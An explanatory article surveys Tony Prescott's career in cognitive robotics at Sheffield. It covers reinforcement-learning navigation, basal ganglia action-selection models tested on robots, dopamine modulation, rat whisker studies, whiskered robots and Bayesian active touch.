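# Tony Prescott: a career in psychology, artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield

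## Training in psychology and AI, and first work at Sheffield

Tony Prescott is Professor of Cognitive Robotics at the University of Sheffield in England. He came to robotics from psychology. In much of his research, he takes an idea about how brains work, turns it into a program that can run a real or simulated robot, and tests whether the resulting behaviour resembles an animal's. He has published more than 250 papers, according to BCS Edinburgh Branch's *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the notice for a public talk, and is a fellow of the British Psychological Society.

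Prescott settled on psychology at sixteen after reading a biography of Carl Jung, according to his AbeBooks author page, *Tony Prescott*. His University of Sheffield staff profile, *Professor Tony Prescott*, lists an MA in psychology from Edinburgh, an MSc in applied artificial intelligence from Aberdeen and a PhD in machine learning from Sheffield. Prescott dates his doctoral thesis to 1993 in his later papers.

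### Learning to steer

By 1991 he was working in Sheffield's Artificial Intelligence and Vision Research Unit alongside John Mayhew. That year, their paper *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning* described a simulated vehicle that learned by itself not to hit things. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal of reward or punishment. It suited Prescott's training because it developed from both psychology and engineering. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning*, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of animal conditioning already based learning on the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. In engineering, Christopher Watkins had shown in 1989 that reinforcement learning methods approximate dynamic programming, a standard mathematical technique for finding the best way to control a system.

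Other researchers had built robots that moved around using fixed reflexes, and had found that simple wiring could produce quite elaborate behaviour in a complicated room. Prescott and Mayhew wanted the vehicle to learn its reflexes. This is difficult because a crash follows a series of movements, any of which may have been the mistake, and the crash alone doesn't show which one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

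Their vehicle, the "sprite", was a square 30 centimetres across in a walled space five metres by five. Its only sensor was a simulated laser range-finder with three rays, one straight ahead and one at 60 degrees to either side, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle. Limits on acceleration and braking kept it from dodging implausibly fast. After a collision it backed off a little and set out again at a random angle.

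Prescott and Mayhew trained it with a variant of the adaptive critic, a method due to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton. The program has two parts. A critic holds a value, V, for every situation, which is its forecast of the reward to come. A policy chooses the movement. After each time step the program works out a prediction error:

r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward or penalty just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example with invented numbers, the vehicle hits nothing and any other reward is left out, so r = 0, while γ = 0.9, V(now) = −0.2 and V(next) = −0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − (−0.2) = −0.25. The vehicle has moved into a worse position than the critic predicted, so the program lowers V(now) and makes the action taken there less likely, even though no collision has happened yet. Over many runs, the penalty for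 crashing spreads back to the situations that tend to lead to a crash. To speed this up, the program also applied each correction, with decreasing strength, to the last four situations, which it stored.

For each situation, the policy held an average and a spread for forward speed and another pair for turning, and it drew each movement at random from these. A positive error shifted the average towards the movement just tried, and a negative error shifted it away. The spread narrowed when movements close to the average turned out well and widened when they turned out badly, so the vehicle experimented less as its driving improved. The range of acceptable movements ended up narrow in tight corners but stayed wide in the open.

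The vehicle therefore had five functions to store (the critic's values, the two averages and the two spreads), each covering every combination of three distances. Prescott and Mayhew stored them in CMACs, lookup tables that James Albus had introduced in 1971 in a theory of the cerebellum. They divided the range of each ray into five bins, so the three rays together gave a grid of 125 boxes, each holding one number. Each function used five such grids, slightly offset from one another, and its value at any point was the average of the five boxes containing that point. The five functions together took 3,125 numbers, which held everything the vehicle learned. Neighbouring situations shared boxes, so what it learned in one place carried over to places that looked similar.

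A vehicle penalised only for collisions does best by sitting still or circling in a small clear patch, so Prescott and Mayhew also rewarded it for keeping close to a set speed. They started every value in the critic at the highest reward the vehicle could get. A mediocre routine then brings less reward than the critic predicts, and the vehicle continues to try alternatives.

Before training, the vehicle travelled about 0.9 metres between collisions. After 50,000 steps it travelled 47.4 metres, averaged over ten runs, and its speed had more than doubled. Its learned response depended on the distance to the obstacle ahead. At 9 centimetres it braked and reversed, while at 74 centimetres it turned sharply without slowing down. The policy was roughly symmetrical between left and right, as expected, except that the vehicle had learned a bias towards one side, which broke the deadlock when obstacles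 were equally close on both. Although the program does no planning, the vehicle could carry out what looks like a planned manoeuvre when placed too near a wall to swerve, stopping, backing off, turning and driving on.

The fifty-fold improvement was measured against a vehicle that had learned nothing and was set to drive forwards. Prescott and Mayhew did not test a hand-built controller on the same course, so the result doesn't show whether learned reflexes are better than designed ones. It does show that a vehicle can learn good reflexes from three distances and a penalty. They reported only a limited loss of performance when the vehicle was moved to an unfamiliar layout, but gave no figure, and they called the results preliminary. They intended the system for a real robot.

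### Habits and maps

The sprite could not go anywhere in particular. It had no record of where things were, and a goal out of sight meant nothing to it. His thesis, *Explorations in Reinforcement and Model-based Learning*, paired the sprite's way of learning with one that builds a model of the world, and a year later Prescott (1994), in *Spatial Learning and Representation in Animats*, set out the contrast in terms he took from psychology. (An animat is a simulated animal or a robot built along the same lines.)

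Dispositional learning gradually produces habits and skills through reward or punishment, and what the animal learns is useful for the task in which it learned it. Representational learning produces knowledge of how things are related, such as which places are near each other. It needs no reward, and the animal can later use the knowledge for new purposes. In mammals, damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, impairs representational learning but not habits. Prescott noted that nearly all animals form habits, whereas representational learning appears mainly in birds and mammals. In his view, roboticists had so far built the equivalent of the simpler animals, and a robot that had to find its way to places it could not see would need some kind of map.

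Sutton had already described this combination in 1990, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. In his Dyna design, a program learns by trial and error, builds a model of its world as it goes, and uses the model to plan routes. Prescott asked what the model should look like when the world is physical space and the sensors are poor.

Prescott disagreed with the many roboticists who preferred topological maps to metric ones. A topological map records only which places connect, as a map of the London Underground does, while a metric map records distance and direction. These roboticists thought topological maps were more robust and needed fewer resources. But a robot can build one only if it knows when it has returned to a place, and different corners look much the same to a sonar sensor. Builders often solved this by recording how far the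 robot had travelled, which meant using distance again. A robot also cannot use a topological map to find a short cut across ground it has never crossed. Prescott thought the older metric systems were fragile because their designers insisted on fitting every observation into one accurate global map. He proposed that the robot instead keep many small, partial maps, which would overlap and sometimes disagree, and combine them only when it needed to get somewhere.

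Some of his best evidence came from Thomas Collett and colleagues, who had trained gerbils to find food midway between two landmarks and then moved the landmarks twice as far apart. The gerbils searched in two places, each at the right distance and direction from one landmark, rather than in the new middle. When there were three landmarks and one was moved, they searched mostly at the spot that matched the other two. These results fit a set of separate records better than a single map. One objection is that keeping so many records takes memory and attention. Prescott answered that much of the work could run in parallel, and that an animal might store more about its nest than about less important places. He offered the scheme as a hypothesis to test on real robots.

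Prescott did have a working simulation. *Spatial Representation for Navigation in Animats* (Prescott, 1996) gave the full account of a mapping system that he had partly described in the thesis. The system uses a geometric method he took from the neuroscientist David Zipser. Given three landmarks that are not in a line, the position of any other place on flat ground is a weighted sum of their positions, and the weights stay the same wherever the observer stands. Suppose an animat sees landmarks at (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5), and food at (2, 3). The weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. Later, from another spot and facing another way, it sees the same landmarks at (5, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 1), but the food is hidden. The same weights give the food's new position, (3, 2), so the animat needs to store only the three weights, not a map. It can also locate a hidden landmark in this way and then use that landmark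 in a new group of three, repeating the calculation to locate places farther beyond its view.

Errors grow with every hop. They are worst when three landmarks stand nearly in line. Prescott showed that such groups produce large weights, so the program could prefer estimates built on small ones. He tested the system in a world of fifty landmarks, with noise in the animat's perception and 100,000 steps of random wandering in which to learn. The animat was somewhat inaccurate when it pointed straight at a distant target, but it homed in on the target when it moved from one group of landmarks to the next and corrected itself with what it saw on the way. The weight test improved estimates in about 60 per cent of cases, made no difference in 16 per cent and made them worse in about 24 per cent.

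The simulation made the task easier by letting the animat always identify the landmark it was looking at, although Prescott had said that topological maps could not depend on reliable recognition. He acknowledged that he had set this problem aside, and suggested that knowing roughly where a landmark should be would help in recognising it.

### Teaching the combination

Meanwhile, Sheffield was trying to teach undergraduates the mix of subjects that Prescott had combined for himself over three degrees. Cognitive science is the study of mind that combines psychology, computing, neuroscience and philosophy, and Sheffield was among the first British universities to offer an undergraduate degree in it. Prescott and Gurney (1999) described the degree's history in *Almost a decade of Cognitive Science at Sheffield*. Both had taught on it and helped to run it through the 1990s. Kevin Gurney also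 became one of Prescott's main partners in modelling the brain.

The first students arrived in 1990, on a course that the departments of psychology, computer science and control engineering ran together. This arrangement lasted only a year, because running the course across three departments took too much administration and the engineers' courses on control and robotics, though relevant in theory, did not interest the students. Psychology and computer science continued the course without control engineering.

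Programming caused the most trouble. A minority of students never took to it, and a significant number left, generally in their first year. The staff cut the compulsory computing several times and in 1997 dropped software design from the core. Mathematics courses borrowed from other departments did not work either, and the staff eventually found that only a primer written for their own students worked. There was also no agreement on what the core of the subject was. Most people in the field took thinking to be a kind of computation, but by the 1990s researchers on autonomous robots were questioning whether minds need internal representations at all. Prescott had worked on both sides of that argument, with a vehicle that had no map and an animat that needed several. He and Gurney worried that students who met the challenge from robotics too early would dismiss the computational view too readily,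 so they kept the detailed treatment for the final year.

Recruitment was the other difficulty. The course always filled its places, but it took some effort, while the psychology degree had far more applicants than it could take. Prescott and Gurney suspected that sixth-formers did not know what "cognitive science" meant and could not see what job it led to. Many of those who enrolled thought of themselves as psychology students.

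In 1997 the two departments agreed on what Prescott and Gurney call a "parting of the ways". Computer science, which had recruited more staff in artificial intelligence, proposed its own degree in AI and computing. Psychology started a degree in "Psychology and Cognitive Science", which offered an easier route to professional recognition as a psychologist and left programming and non-statistical mathematics until the second year. About 17 students a year took the course. Both departments felt some relief, but Prescott and Gurney admit that they gave up one of the original aims, to produce graduates ready for research in the field. They are fairly frank about how hard it was to teach eighteen-year-olds in three years what Prescott had learned one subject at a time, though they give no drop-out figures. They thought it too soon to tell whether the new degree was an improvement.

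By then he had moved from the AI and vision unit to the Department of Psychology. According to the University of Sheffield, he founded the Adaptive Behaviour Research Group in 1996 and later co-directed it. The group's page *Models of the ABRG in Sheffield, UK* also places it in the psychology department and presents computational models by its members, including one of the control of eye movements. Prescott says in a description of his research on an older University of Sheffield staff page, *Professor Tony Prescott*, that robotics helps to explain how the brain organises control, that the evolution of the brain suggests designs for robots, and that robots can be used to test hypotheses that would be hard to investigate in living animals.

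## Models of the brain built with Peter Redgrave and Kevin Gurney

In the psychology department, Prescott worked with his colleagues Peter Redgrave and Kevin Gurney on how the brain chooses what to do next. Redgrave had studied the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head towards sudden events, and knew the anatomy and the animal experiments. Gurney turned neural circuits into equations and led the modelling papers. Prescott knew how roboticists had tried to make one machine pursue several goals.

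### The selection problem

Action selection is the problem of deciding which of several competing behaviours controls the body at a given moment. A hungry, thirsty animal that sees a threat, for example, cannot eat, drink and run at the same time. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia evolved as a central switch to solve this problem. The basal ganglia are a group of connected structures deep in the vertebrate brain, involved in movement, habit and choice. *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 1998) presents the proposal briefly, and *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) gives the full argument.

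Part of their argument was that a central switch needs fewer connections. If every behaviour inhibits every other directly, n behaviours need n(n − 1) connections, which makes 380 for twenty behaviours. A central switch needs one connection in and one out for each behaviour, or 40 in all, and a new behaviour adds only two more. A separate switch also allows evolution to change one behaviour without upsetting how the animal chooses among the rest. But the switch has to compare behaviours driven by different states, such as hunger and fear, so it needs a common measure, called salience, of how strong the case is for carrying out a given action now.

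The anatomy of the basal ganglia fits this proposal. They receive signals from almost the whole cortex and, through the thalamus, from the brainstem, and they send their output to areas that control movement. Their main parts appear in all the vertebrate groups. When researchers used a drug to silence the output in rats, the animals could not resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it, but they still coordinated head and mouth perfectly well. The basal ganglia therefore seem to permit such movements, while other circuits coordinate them.

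Redgrave and his co-authors did not think that all selection in the brain happens in the basal ganglia. They called their proposals "broad-brush" and left open whether the unit of selection is a whole activity, such as feeding, or the use of one limb.

### How the circuit picks a winner

The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the motor systems they reach, so at rest they block all actions. The circuit selects an action by removing this inhibition from the motor systems that produce it.

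Each candidate action has its own channel. Signals carrying the action's salience enter the circuit at the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. The striatum inhibits the output neurons of that channel, which releases the action. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons of all the channels, which suppresses every action more strongly. An action is selected only if the inhibition in its own channel outweighs the excitation produced by all the channels together.

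A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates this. Let the inhibitory output of each channel be:

0.2 + 0.5 × (sum of saliences) − own salience

The 0.2 stands for the constant inhibition, the middle term for the diffuse excitation and the last term for the focused inhibition. If three actions have saliences of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the saliences sum to 1.2 and the outputs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. If an action is released when its output falls below 0.15, only the first runs. If the second action's salience then rises to 0.7, the sum becomes 1.5 and the first two actions both have outputs of 0.25, so neither runs.

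The full model appeared in two papers, the first of which was *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001). Besides the selection pathway just described, the paper describes a control pathway, running through the globus pallidus, that adjusts the balance between excitation and inhibition, for instance when the number of competitors changes. In each structure, one simple unit represented all the neurons of a channel. In simulation, the channel with the largest input always ended up with the smallest output, and control passed quickly to a rival whose input suddenly grew. In 2002, Mark Humphries and Gurney extended the model with a loop through the thalamus and back to the cortex. A selected action strengthens its own input through this loop, which helps it to keep control.

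### The model in a robot

This work showed that the circuit could select among signals the modellers had made by hand. In *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (2006), Prescott, Montes González and colleagues tested whether it could select among actions by connecting the extended model to a Khepera, a cylindrical robot 6 centimetres across with two driven wheels and a gripper. They based its task on what a hungry rat does in an unfamiliar box. The rat first keeps to the walls, and later collects food from the middle and carries it to a corner to eat. The robot's walled arena was 55 centimetres square, with small cylinders as food and two lit corners as nests. The robot could look for a cylinder, pick one up, look for a wall, follow a wall, or put a cylinder down in a nest.

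The program calculated a salience for each of these five behaviours about seven times a second. For picking up a cylinder the formula was:

0.21 × cylinder − 0.15 × gripper − 0.18 × fear + 0.18 × hunger + 0.78 × busy + 0.25

"Cylinder" is +1 when the robot detects a cylinder in front of it and −1 otherwise, and "gripper" is +1 when the gripper holds something and −1 when empty. Fear and hunger run from 0 to 1. Fear fades with time, while hunger grows until the robot delivers a cylinder.

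Suppose that fear is 0.2, hunger is 0.8 and the gripper is empty. With no cylinder in view, picking up has a salience of 0.30 and looking for a cylinder, which has its own formula, has 0.59, so the robot searches. When it detects a cylinder, the values change to 0.72 and 0.35, and it starts to pick the cylinder up. It must then back away to make room for its arm, which makes it lose sight of the cylinder. The values would return to 0.30 and 0.59, and the robot would stop halfway, but the "busy" term prevents this by adding 0.78 to the salience of picking up during the critical part of the movement.

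The output of the model basal ganglia then scaled each behaviour's commands to the motors. Each behaviour had a channel with a gate, which was shut when the channel's output was at or above its resting level of 0.169 and fully open when the output was zero. A half-open gate weakened the commands and slowed the robot, and two open gates mixed the commands of two behaviours. Prescott and colleagues counted a selection as clean if one gate was at least 95 per cent open and all the others were less than 5 per cent open.

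In five trials of five minutes each, 84 per cent of selections were clean. In 10 per cent the gates opened only partly, and in 6 per cent nothing was selected. The robot never mixed a fully selected behaviour with another. It kept to the walls at first, then fetched cylinders as its simulated fear faded and its simulated hunger grew. On about a tenth of the time steps, it stayed with a behaviour even though another had become more salient, which kept it from dithering.

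The model also matched a study of rats which had found that, among the output neurons whose firing changed with movement, 79 per cent fired more. This result is puzzling if the basal ganglia release movement by reducing their output. In the robot, the average output of the losing channels during clean selection was 182 per cent of its level when nothing was selected. With one winner and several losers, most output neurons should therefore fire more. The exact proportions mean little, since the designers chose to have five behaviours, but nobody had built in the increase to fit these recordings.

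When the experimenters added 0.4 to every salience, the robot delivered no cylinders in five trials. It would repeatedly approach a cylinder, back up as if to grasp it, then drive forward without lowering its arm and push the cylinder along. Partly opened rival channels had weakened the feedback to the winning channel, which switched off the busy signal. *Brain-inspired biomimetic robot control*, a later review of the engineering, treats the trouble with two strong competitors as a limitation. Prescott and his co-authors compared the robot's behaviour with that of animals in conflict, which also alternate between two acts or leave them unfinished. The resemblance is suggestive, but a badly designed controller might behave the same way.

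### Too little dopamine and too much

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that changes how strongly neurons in the striatum respond to their inputs. In the 2006 test, its simulated background level stayed at 0.2, and the paper left the effects of changing it to a separate article. The same five authors published that article eighteen years later as *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024). In the model, more dopamine strengthens the input to the selection pathway and weakens the input to the control pathway, and both changes make actions easier to release.

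The robot ran at eighteen dopamine levels from 0.03 to 0.46, with at least five two-minute trials at each. To succeed, it had to find and follow a wall, and later deliver a cylinder. It succeeded in all thirty trials at levels between 0.20 and 0.28.

At 0.12 and below, the robot moved slowly in every run. At 0.03 it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial despite having reason to move, compared with 2 seconds at intermediate levels. Sometimes it dropped a behaviour too early. In most trials at 0.12 it failed to raise its arm after the pickup, mistook the arm for an obstacle and circled slowly until time ran out. Above 0.3, commands from losing behaviours leaked to the motors. It fumbled cylinders and lost track of walls, and at 0.46 it failed every trial.

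The robot's motivation also affected its performance. At a dopamine level of 0.15 it did better when it found its first cylinder late, because by then it was hungrier and picking up a cylinder had a higher salience. At 0.40 and 0.43 it did better when it found one early. Prescott and colleagues compare the robot's slowness at low dopamine levels with Parkinson's disease, in which people lose dopamine in the striatum and have trouble starting and sustaining movement. They note that researchers have linked excess dopamine to Tourette's syndrome and schizophrenia. These are analogies drawn from a robot with only five behaviours.

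The same experiments show what a robot adds to a simulation. In simulation, the model predicted that high dopamine would make the robot attempt two things at once, but the robot often switched between behaviours too much instead. While it was following a wall, leaked commands from cylinder-seeking pushed it slightly off course. It then lost contact with the wall, which reduced the salience of wall-following and let another behaviour take over. At dopamine levels of 0.40 and 0.43, even successful runs took about 21 separate bouts of behaviour to do what needs seven, while a version that blocked all leakage took about nine. The simulation could not have shown this, because its outputs had no effect on its next inputs. At intermediate dopamine levels, the robot's selections were clean 89 to 95 per cent of the time, against 73 to 81 per cent in the simulation, because its own behaviour seldom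 led it into the hardest competitions.

### Whether a working robot explains a brain

A robot can behave well without working as the brain does. In this robot, only the model of the basal ganglia and their loop through the thalamus copied anatomy. Its makers engineered the five behaviours and the busy signal, and tuned the salience weights by hand while watching the robot. A critic could attribute the good behaviour to that tuning.

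Prescott and colleagues raised this problem themselves and answered that no model of a whole behaviour can avoid engineered parts, because nobody has the data to simulate everything. The modeller must therefore describe those parts fully, connect them to the neural model in a biologically plausible way, and look for counterparts in the brain when they turn out to matter. The busy signal did matter, and they suggested that it may correspond to copies of motor commands, which many nerve fibres carry to the basal ganglia and whose purpose had no agreed explanation. Experimenters can look for evidence of this link. The researchers claimed that the robot as a whole was an "existence proof" that a circuit wired like this can select actions in a physical body.

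This shows that the circuit could select actions, but not that animals use it that way, and other circuits can select actions too. In *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) built a more detailed model from monkey data. Its two main routes through the basal ganglia overlap heavily, and it also selected actions. They still called action selection a hypothesis and the roles of the pathways debated. Support for the general idea has therefore grown, while the particular division into selection and control pathways is less certain. Choosing between the models will require recordings from animals, like those from the rats.

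### Is the dopamine signal too early?

Dopamine neurons also fire in brief bursts, and in 1999 the three challenged the leading explanation for them. Wolfram Schultz and others had proposed that a burst signals a reward better than the animal predicted. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is the prediction error of reinforcement learning, which had trained Prescott's simulated vehicle. The evidence for this explanation was strong. Unexpected rewards cause a burst. Once a light or tone reliably predicts the reward, the burst follows the light or tone instead, and if the reward then doesn't come, firing dips at the moment it was due.

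Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *Is the short-latency dopamine response too short to signal reward error?*, argued that dopamine neurons respond too early to signal reward error. The neurons' burst of firing typically starts 70 to 100 milliseconds after something appears. The eyes usually take 180 to 200 milliseconds to begin moving towards it, and the animal cannot examine it in detail until then. The neurons would have to signal how good the thing is before the animal has properly seen what it is. They also fire at sudden novel events, which could as easily be bad as good. In one experiment, they fired when a box that never held food opened next to one that did. The monkey looked at the opened box but did not reach for it.

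Based on their view of the basal ganglia, Redgrave and colleagues proposed instead that the dopamine burst helps the animal to drop what it is doing and attend to something that may matter. In the usual experiments, a reward always makes the animal switch in this way, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The researchers interpreted the dip after a missing reward as a brief reduction in switching, since animals generally try again before they give up.

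Some evidence counted against their proposal that dopamine is a signal for switching. Dopamine neurons fired when a monkey's hand touched hidden food but not when it touched an object of similar shape, which looks like a response to value. A switching signal should also occur after unpleasant events, but monkeys' dopamine neurons largely ignored puffs of air and drops of salt water. The three replied that these stimuli were very mild, but accepted that if the finding held up, unpleasant events might need a separate mechanism.

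Both sides have since revised their positions. In *The short-latency dopamine signal* (2006), Redgrave and Gurney acknowledged further experiments in which the bursts behaved as a prediction error should. They kept the timing argument, but now proposed that the signal helps an animal discover which of its own actions caused an unexpected event. Schultz (2016) divided the response into a fast first part, which detects that something has happened, and a later part, which carries the event's value. He thus accepted much of the timing objection for the first part, but still interpreted the response as a whole as a prediction error. Prediction error remains the more influential account, and the two sides now disagree mainly about what the early part is for.

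### Layers of control

The idea of a central switch also changed how Prescott and his colleagues compared brains with robots. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had introduced a layered control architecture, in which simple reflex-like layers work on their own and higher layers modify them. In Brooks's version a higher layer can override a lower one, but a lower layer can never interrupt a higher one. In their 1999 proposal, Redgrave and colleagues saw similarities between this architecture and the nervous system, but thought its order of priority too rigid for a vertebrate. That order also becomes harder to set as more layers are added.

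Rats without a cortex still feed, groom, mate and defend themselves in basic ways, so the lower layers can work alone. But damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts the same behaviours. On this view, the layers share a switching mechanism that can give control to whichever layer has the strongest signal at the moment. The basal ganglia may first have selected among midbrain systems and later, as the forebrain grew, begun selecting among the newer systems too, with little change to their own structure.

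Prescott returned to the subject with Stuart Wilson, a computational neuroscientist at Sheffield, in *Understanding brain functional architecture through robotics*, a review in *Science Robotics* (Prescott and Wilson, 2023). They again described the brain as a layered control system and surveyed robot models of it. They argued that future models should satisfy several kinds of biological evidence at once and combine different modelling methods. Wilson said in the University of Sheffield's announcement, *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition*, that most of the work they reviewed had concentrated on how artificial brains learn, and that he expected the next advances in AI to come from imitating how real brains develop and evolve. According to the announcement, robot AIs were still far from capturing how the brain's subsystems work together. In the abstract of his keynote talk *Brain-inspired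 Cognitive Architectures for Robotics*, Prescott (2025) still ranked how the layers coordinate perception and action among the hardest questions in science.

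## Robots compared with animals and people: work with Nathan Lepora and Paul Verschure

The robot used to test the basal ganglia model did a rat's task with two wheels and a gripper. In their research on touch, Prescott and his colleagues also copied part of the rat's body. They filmed rats to learn how the animals use their whiskers, then tested their findings in biomimetic robots, whose bodies or control systems copy a principle found in an animal.

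A rat relies on its whiskers much as people rely on sight. It sweeps the long ones back and forth, typically six to ten times a second, and senses at the base of each whisker how the shaft bends when it touches something. This is active touch, in which an animal or robot moves its sensor to get better information. *Active touch sensing* (Grant, Itskov and colleagues, 2014), an editorial that Prescott co-wrote, also counts human fingertips and insect antennae as active touch sensors.

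### How rats control their whiskers

Many researchers had studied whisker movements by holding a rat's head still and letting the whiskers sweep through empty air. In these conditions the whiskers on the two sides of the face mostly move together in a regular rhythm. Mitchinson, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Feedback Control in Active Sensing*, instead filmed untrained rats that were free to explore. They analysed 22 clips in which a rat crossing a bare floor touched an upright surface with one of its front whiskers. In each clip they tracked two whiskers farther back, one on each side of the face, that never reached the surface.

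The tracked whisker on the side that made contact stopped moving forward an average of 13 milliseconds after the contact, then swung back. The one on the other side continued to its natural stopping point, an average of 29 milliseconds after the contact. Nothing had blocked either whisker, so the rat itself must have cut the first whisker's movement short. Mitchinson and colleagues suspected that a reaction this fast uses a fairly direct nerve circuit.

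The clips were very brief, so the team also made wireless recordings from the whisker muscles of three rats roaming a walled arena. When a rat's nose was within 25 millimetres of one wall and well away from the others, its whisking was about 11 per cent stronger than average on the side away from the wall and about 11 per cent weaker on the side next to it. When the rat was far from every wall, whisking was almost equal on the two sides.

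Mitchinson and colleagues explained these results with two control strategies. "Minimal impingement" keeps the whiskers from bending much, so that touches stay within a narrow range that the nerves can measure finely. "Maximal contact" means touching an object with as many whiskers as possible, so the whiskers on the free side swing forward to where the object probably continues. The rats did not always follow these strategies. A rat heading for something in front of it held its whiskers back less than usual when they met an obstacle at the side, and a rat that showed no interest in an obstacle pushed its other whiskers forward less. The strategies may therefore apply mainly to things the rat is attending to.

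Grant, Mitchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Active touch sensing in the rat*, examined how rats move their whiskers on the sweep after first touching a wall. The ten rats could see very little because of an inherited retinal disease, so they could hardly anticipate the wall before a whisker reached it. From 334 recordings, filmed at 500 frames a second, the researchers selected 60 that showed one sweep before contact and two with contact, and tracked five whiskers in each by hand. By the second contact, the angle between the whiskers had narrowed by more than 20 per cent from its size before the rat found the wall, and the contact lasted over 40 per cent longer than the first.

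Grant and colleagues concluded that the rats were controlling the spacing of their whiskers, and that this brought more whiskers onto the wall. A tilt of the head could also have made the whiskers look closer together from above, but it should have changed the apparent speed of all the whiskers in the same way. Instead, the rear whiskers had sped up until they matched the front ones.

In *Fast Feedback in Active Sensing*, Deutsch, Pietr and colleagues (2012), from another laboratory, also reported that touch quickly alters whisking, though not in quite the same way. They held rats' heads still and placed an object within reach. In about a quarter of sweeps, the whiskers accelerated a second time after contact, which kept the touching whisker on the object for longer. The reaction may depend on what the rat is doing and whether it can move its head.

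### Whiskered robots

Prescott's main engineering partners were at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. According to the University of Sheffield, their joint WhiskerBot project ran from September 2003 to August 2006 and had £430,000 in funding, of which about £150,000 went to Sheffield. Two larger European projects followed. ICEA, on combining cognition, emotion and action, ran from 2006 to 2009 and was worth €8.08 million, with about €0.9 million for Sheffield. Prescott coordinated BIOTACT, on whisker touch, which ran from 2008 to 2011 and was worth €7.8 million, with about €1.4 million for Sheffield.

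The first robot, Whiskerbot, was finished in 2005. Its glass-fibre whiskers were four times life size, and wires that contracted when heated pulled them forward. A model of the rat's whisker follicles converted the bending of the whiskers into simulated nerve signals, and the robot could turn towards what it had touched. But its head was rigidly attached to its body, so it could explore only upright surfaces near the ground. Meanwhile, the films were showing how much rats move their heads and necks to position their whiskers.

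SCRATCHbot, built in 2008, therefore had a movable neck, along with 18 plastic whiskers and ordinary electric motors. Its own movements disturbed the whiskers, however, producing false touch signals. The team added a model of the cerebellum that predicted these signals and removed them. Mitchinson, Pearson and colleagues (2011), in *Biomimetic robots as scientific models*, argue that problems found in a physical robot can also suggest new experiments on animals.

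In *Biomimetic vibrissal sensing for robots* (2011), Pearson, Mitchinson and colleagues used the next robot, Shrewbot, to test what the rat's two strategies achieve. They named it after the Etruscan shrew, which tracks moving prey in the dark by touch. Its 18 whiskers stood in rings around the snout, each with its own motor. They locked the robot's neck and wheels and placed a flat sheet or a dome of Perspex in front of the whiskers, at five positions each. The robot then whisked for ten seconds at three sweeps a second under each of four control programs.

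The baseline program ignored contact. A program for maximal contact alone pushed all the whiskers farther forward after any touch and produced 2.6 times as many contacts as the baseline. When the experimenters added minimal impingement, so that each whisker held back while it was touching something, the figure rose to 3.5 times the baseline. A version of this combined program that prevented a whisker from touching twice in one sweep produced 2.3 times as many contacts as the baseline.

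Holding whiskers back increased the number of contacts because a restrained whisker came off the surface, which ended the restraint, so it swung forward and touched again. Rats also sometimes touch a surface twice in one sweep, and a plausible explanation, based on the robot, is that the restraint acts with a short delay. Restraint also made the touches much more alike in duration, reducing the standard deviation to about an eighth of the baseline figure.

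For this robot, the two strategies together produced more touches and steadier ones. Pearson and colleagues did not measure whether it recognised objects any better, although they say that tests on their earlier robots had suggested it would. They also didn't try a program that always swept the whiskers fully forward, so some of the gain may have come from reaching farther. Nobody knew whether a rat can control each whisker separately, as Shrewbot could. Mitchinson, Pearson and colleagues (2013) later gave the robot a dome-shaped machine called Preybot to hunt.

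### Deciding by touch

Shrewbot's whiskers reacted to touch whether or not the robot could identify the object. Nathan Lepora, who worked with Prescott in Sheffield's psychology department and later moved to the University of Bristol, developed a method for identifying objects by touch. The method also determines where the robot should put its sensor next.

Lepora, Martinez-Hernandez and Prescott (2013), in *A SOLID case for active Bayesian perception in robot touch*, had a robot judge the thickness of a rod by tapping it with an artificial fingertip. What the sensors register depends on the rod, but also on which part of the fingertip meets it. The program therefore holds a probability for every combination of thickness and position, all equal at the start. After each tap it updates them with Bayes' rule:

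P(c | taps so far) = P(this tap | c) × P(c | earlier taps) ÷ S

Here c is one combination, and S is the sum of the same product over all combinations, which makes the new probabilities add to 1. The term P(this tap | c) is how likely such a tap is if c is correct, and the program estimates it from training taps on each rod at each position.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot must tell a thick rod from a thin one at a known position, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. If the reading from the first tap is three times as likely with the thick rod as with the thin one, the thick rod's probability rises to 0.75. A second such reading raises it to 0.9. If the threshold is 0.85, the robot then stops and chooses the thick rod. If the second reading had been equally likely with either rod, the probability would have stayed at 0.75 and the robot would have tapped again. With this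 stopping rule, the robot needs fewer taps in easy cases than in hard ones. Lepora and colleagues took the rule from research on how animals make decisions.

The robot also uses the same probabilities to work out where on the rod its fingertip most likely is. It then moves the fingertip towards a spot where touch works well, in this case the middle of the range, shifts its probabilities by the same distance and taps again. Without the movement, the method is passive, because the fingertip stays where it first landed.

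The test used 80 combinations of five steel rods, 4 to 12 millimetres thick, and sixteen positions. Compared with the passive method, the active one reduced the average error in thickness from 2 millimetres to 0.4 and the error in position from 0.2 millimetres to 0.01. These figures come from simulated decisions. The researchers recorded 320 taps on each rod for testing, and the program drew from these recordings as if the fingertip had moved.

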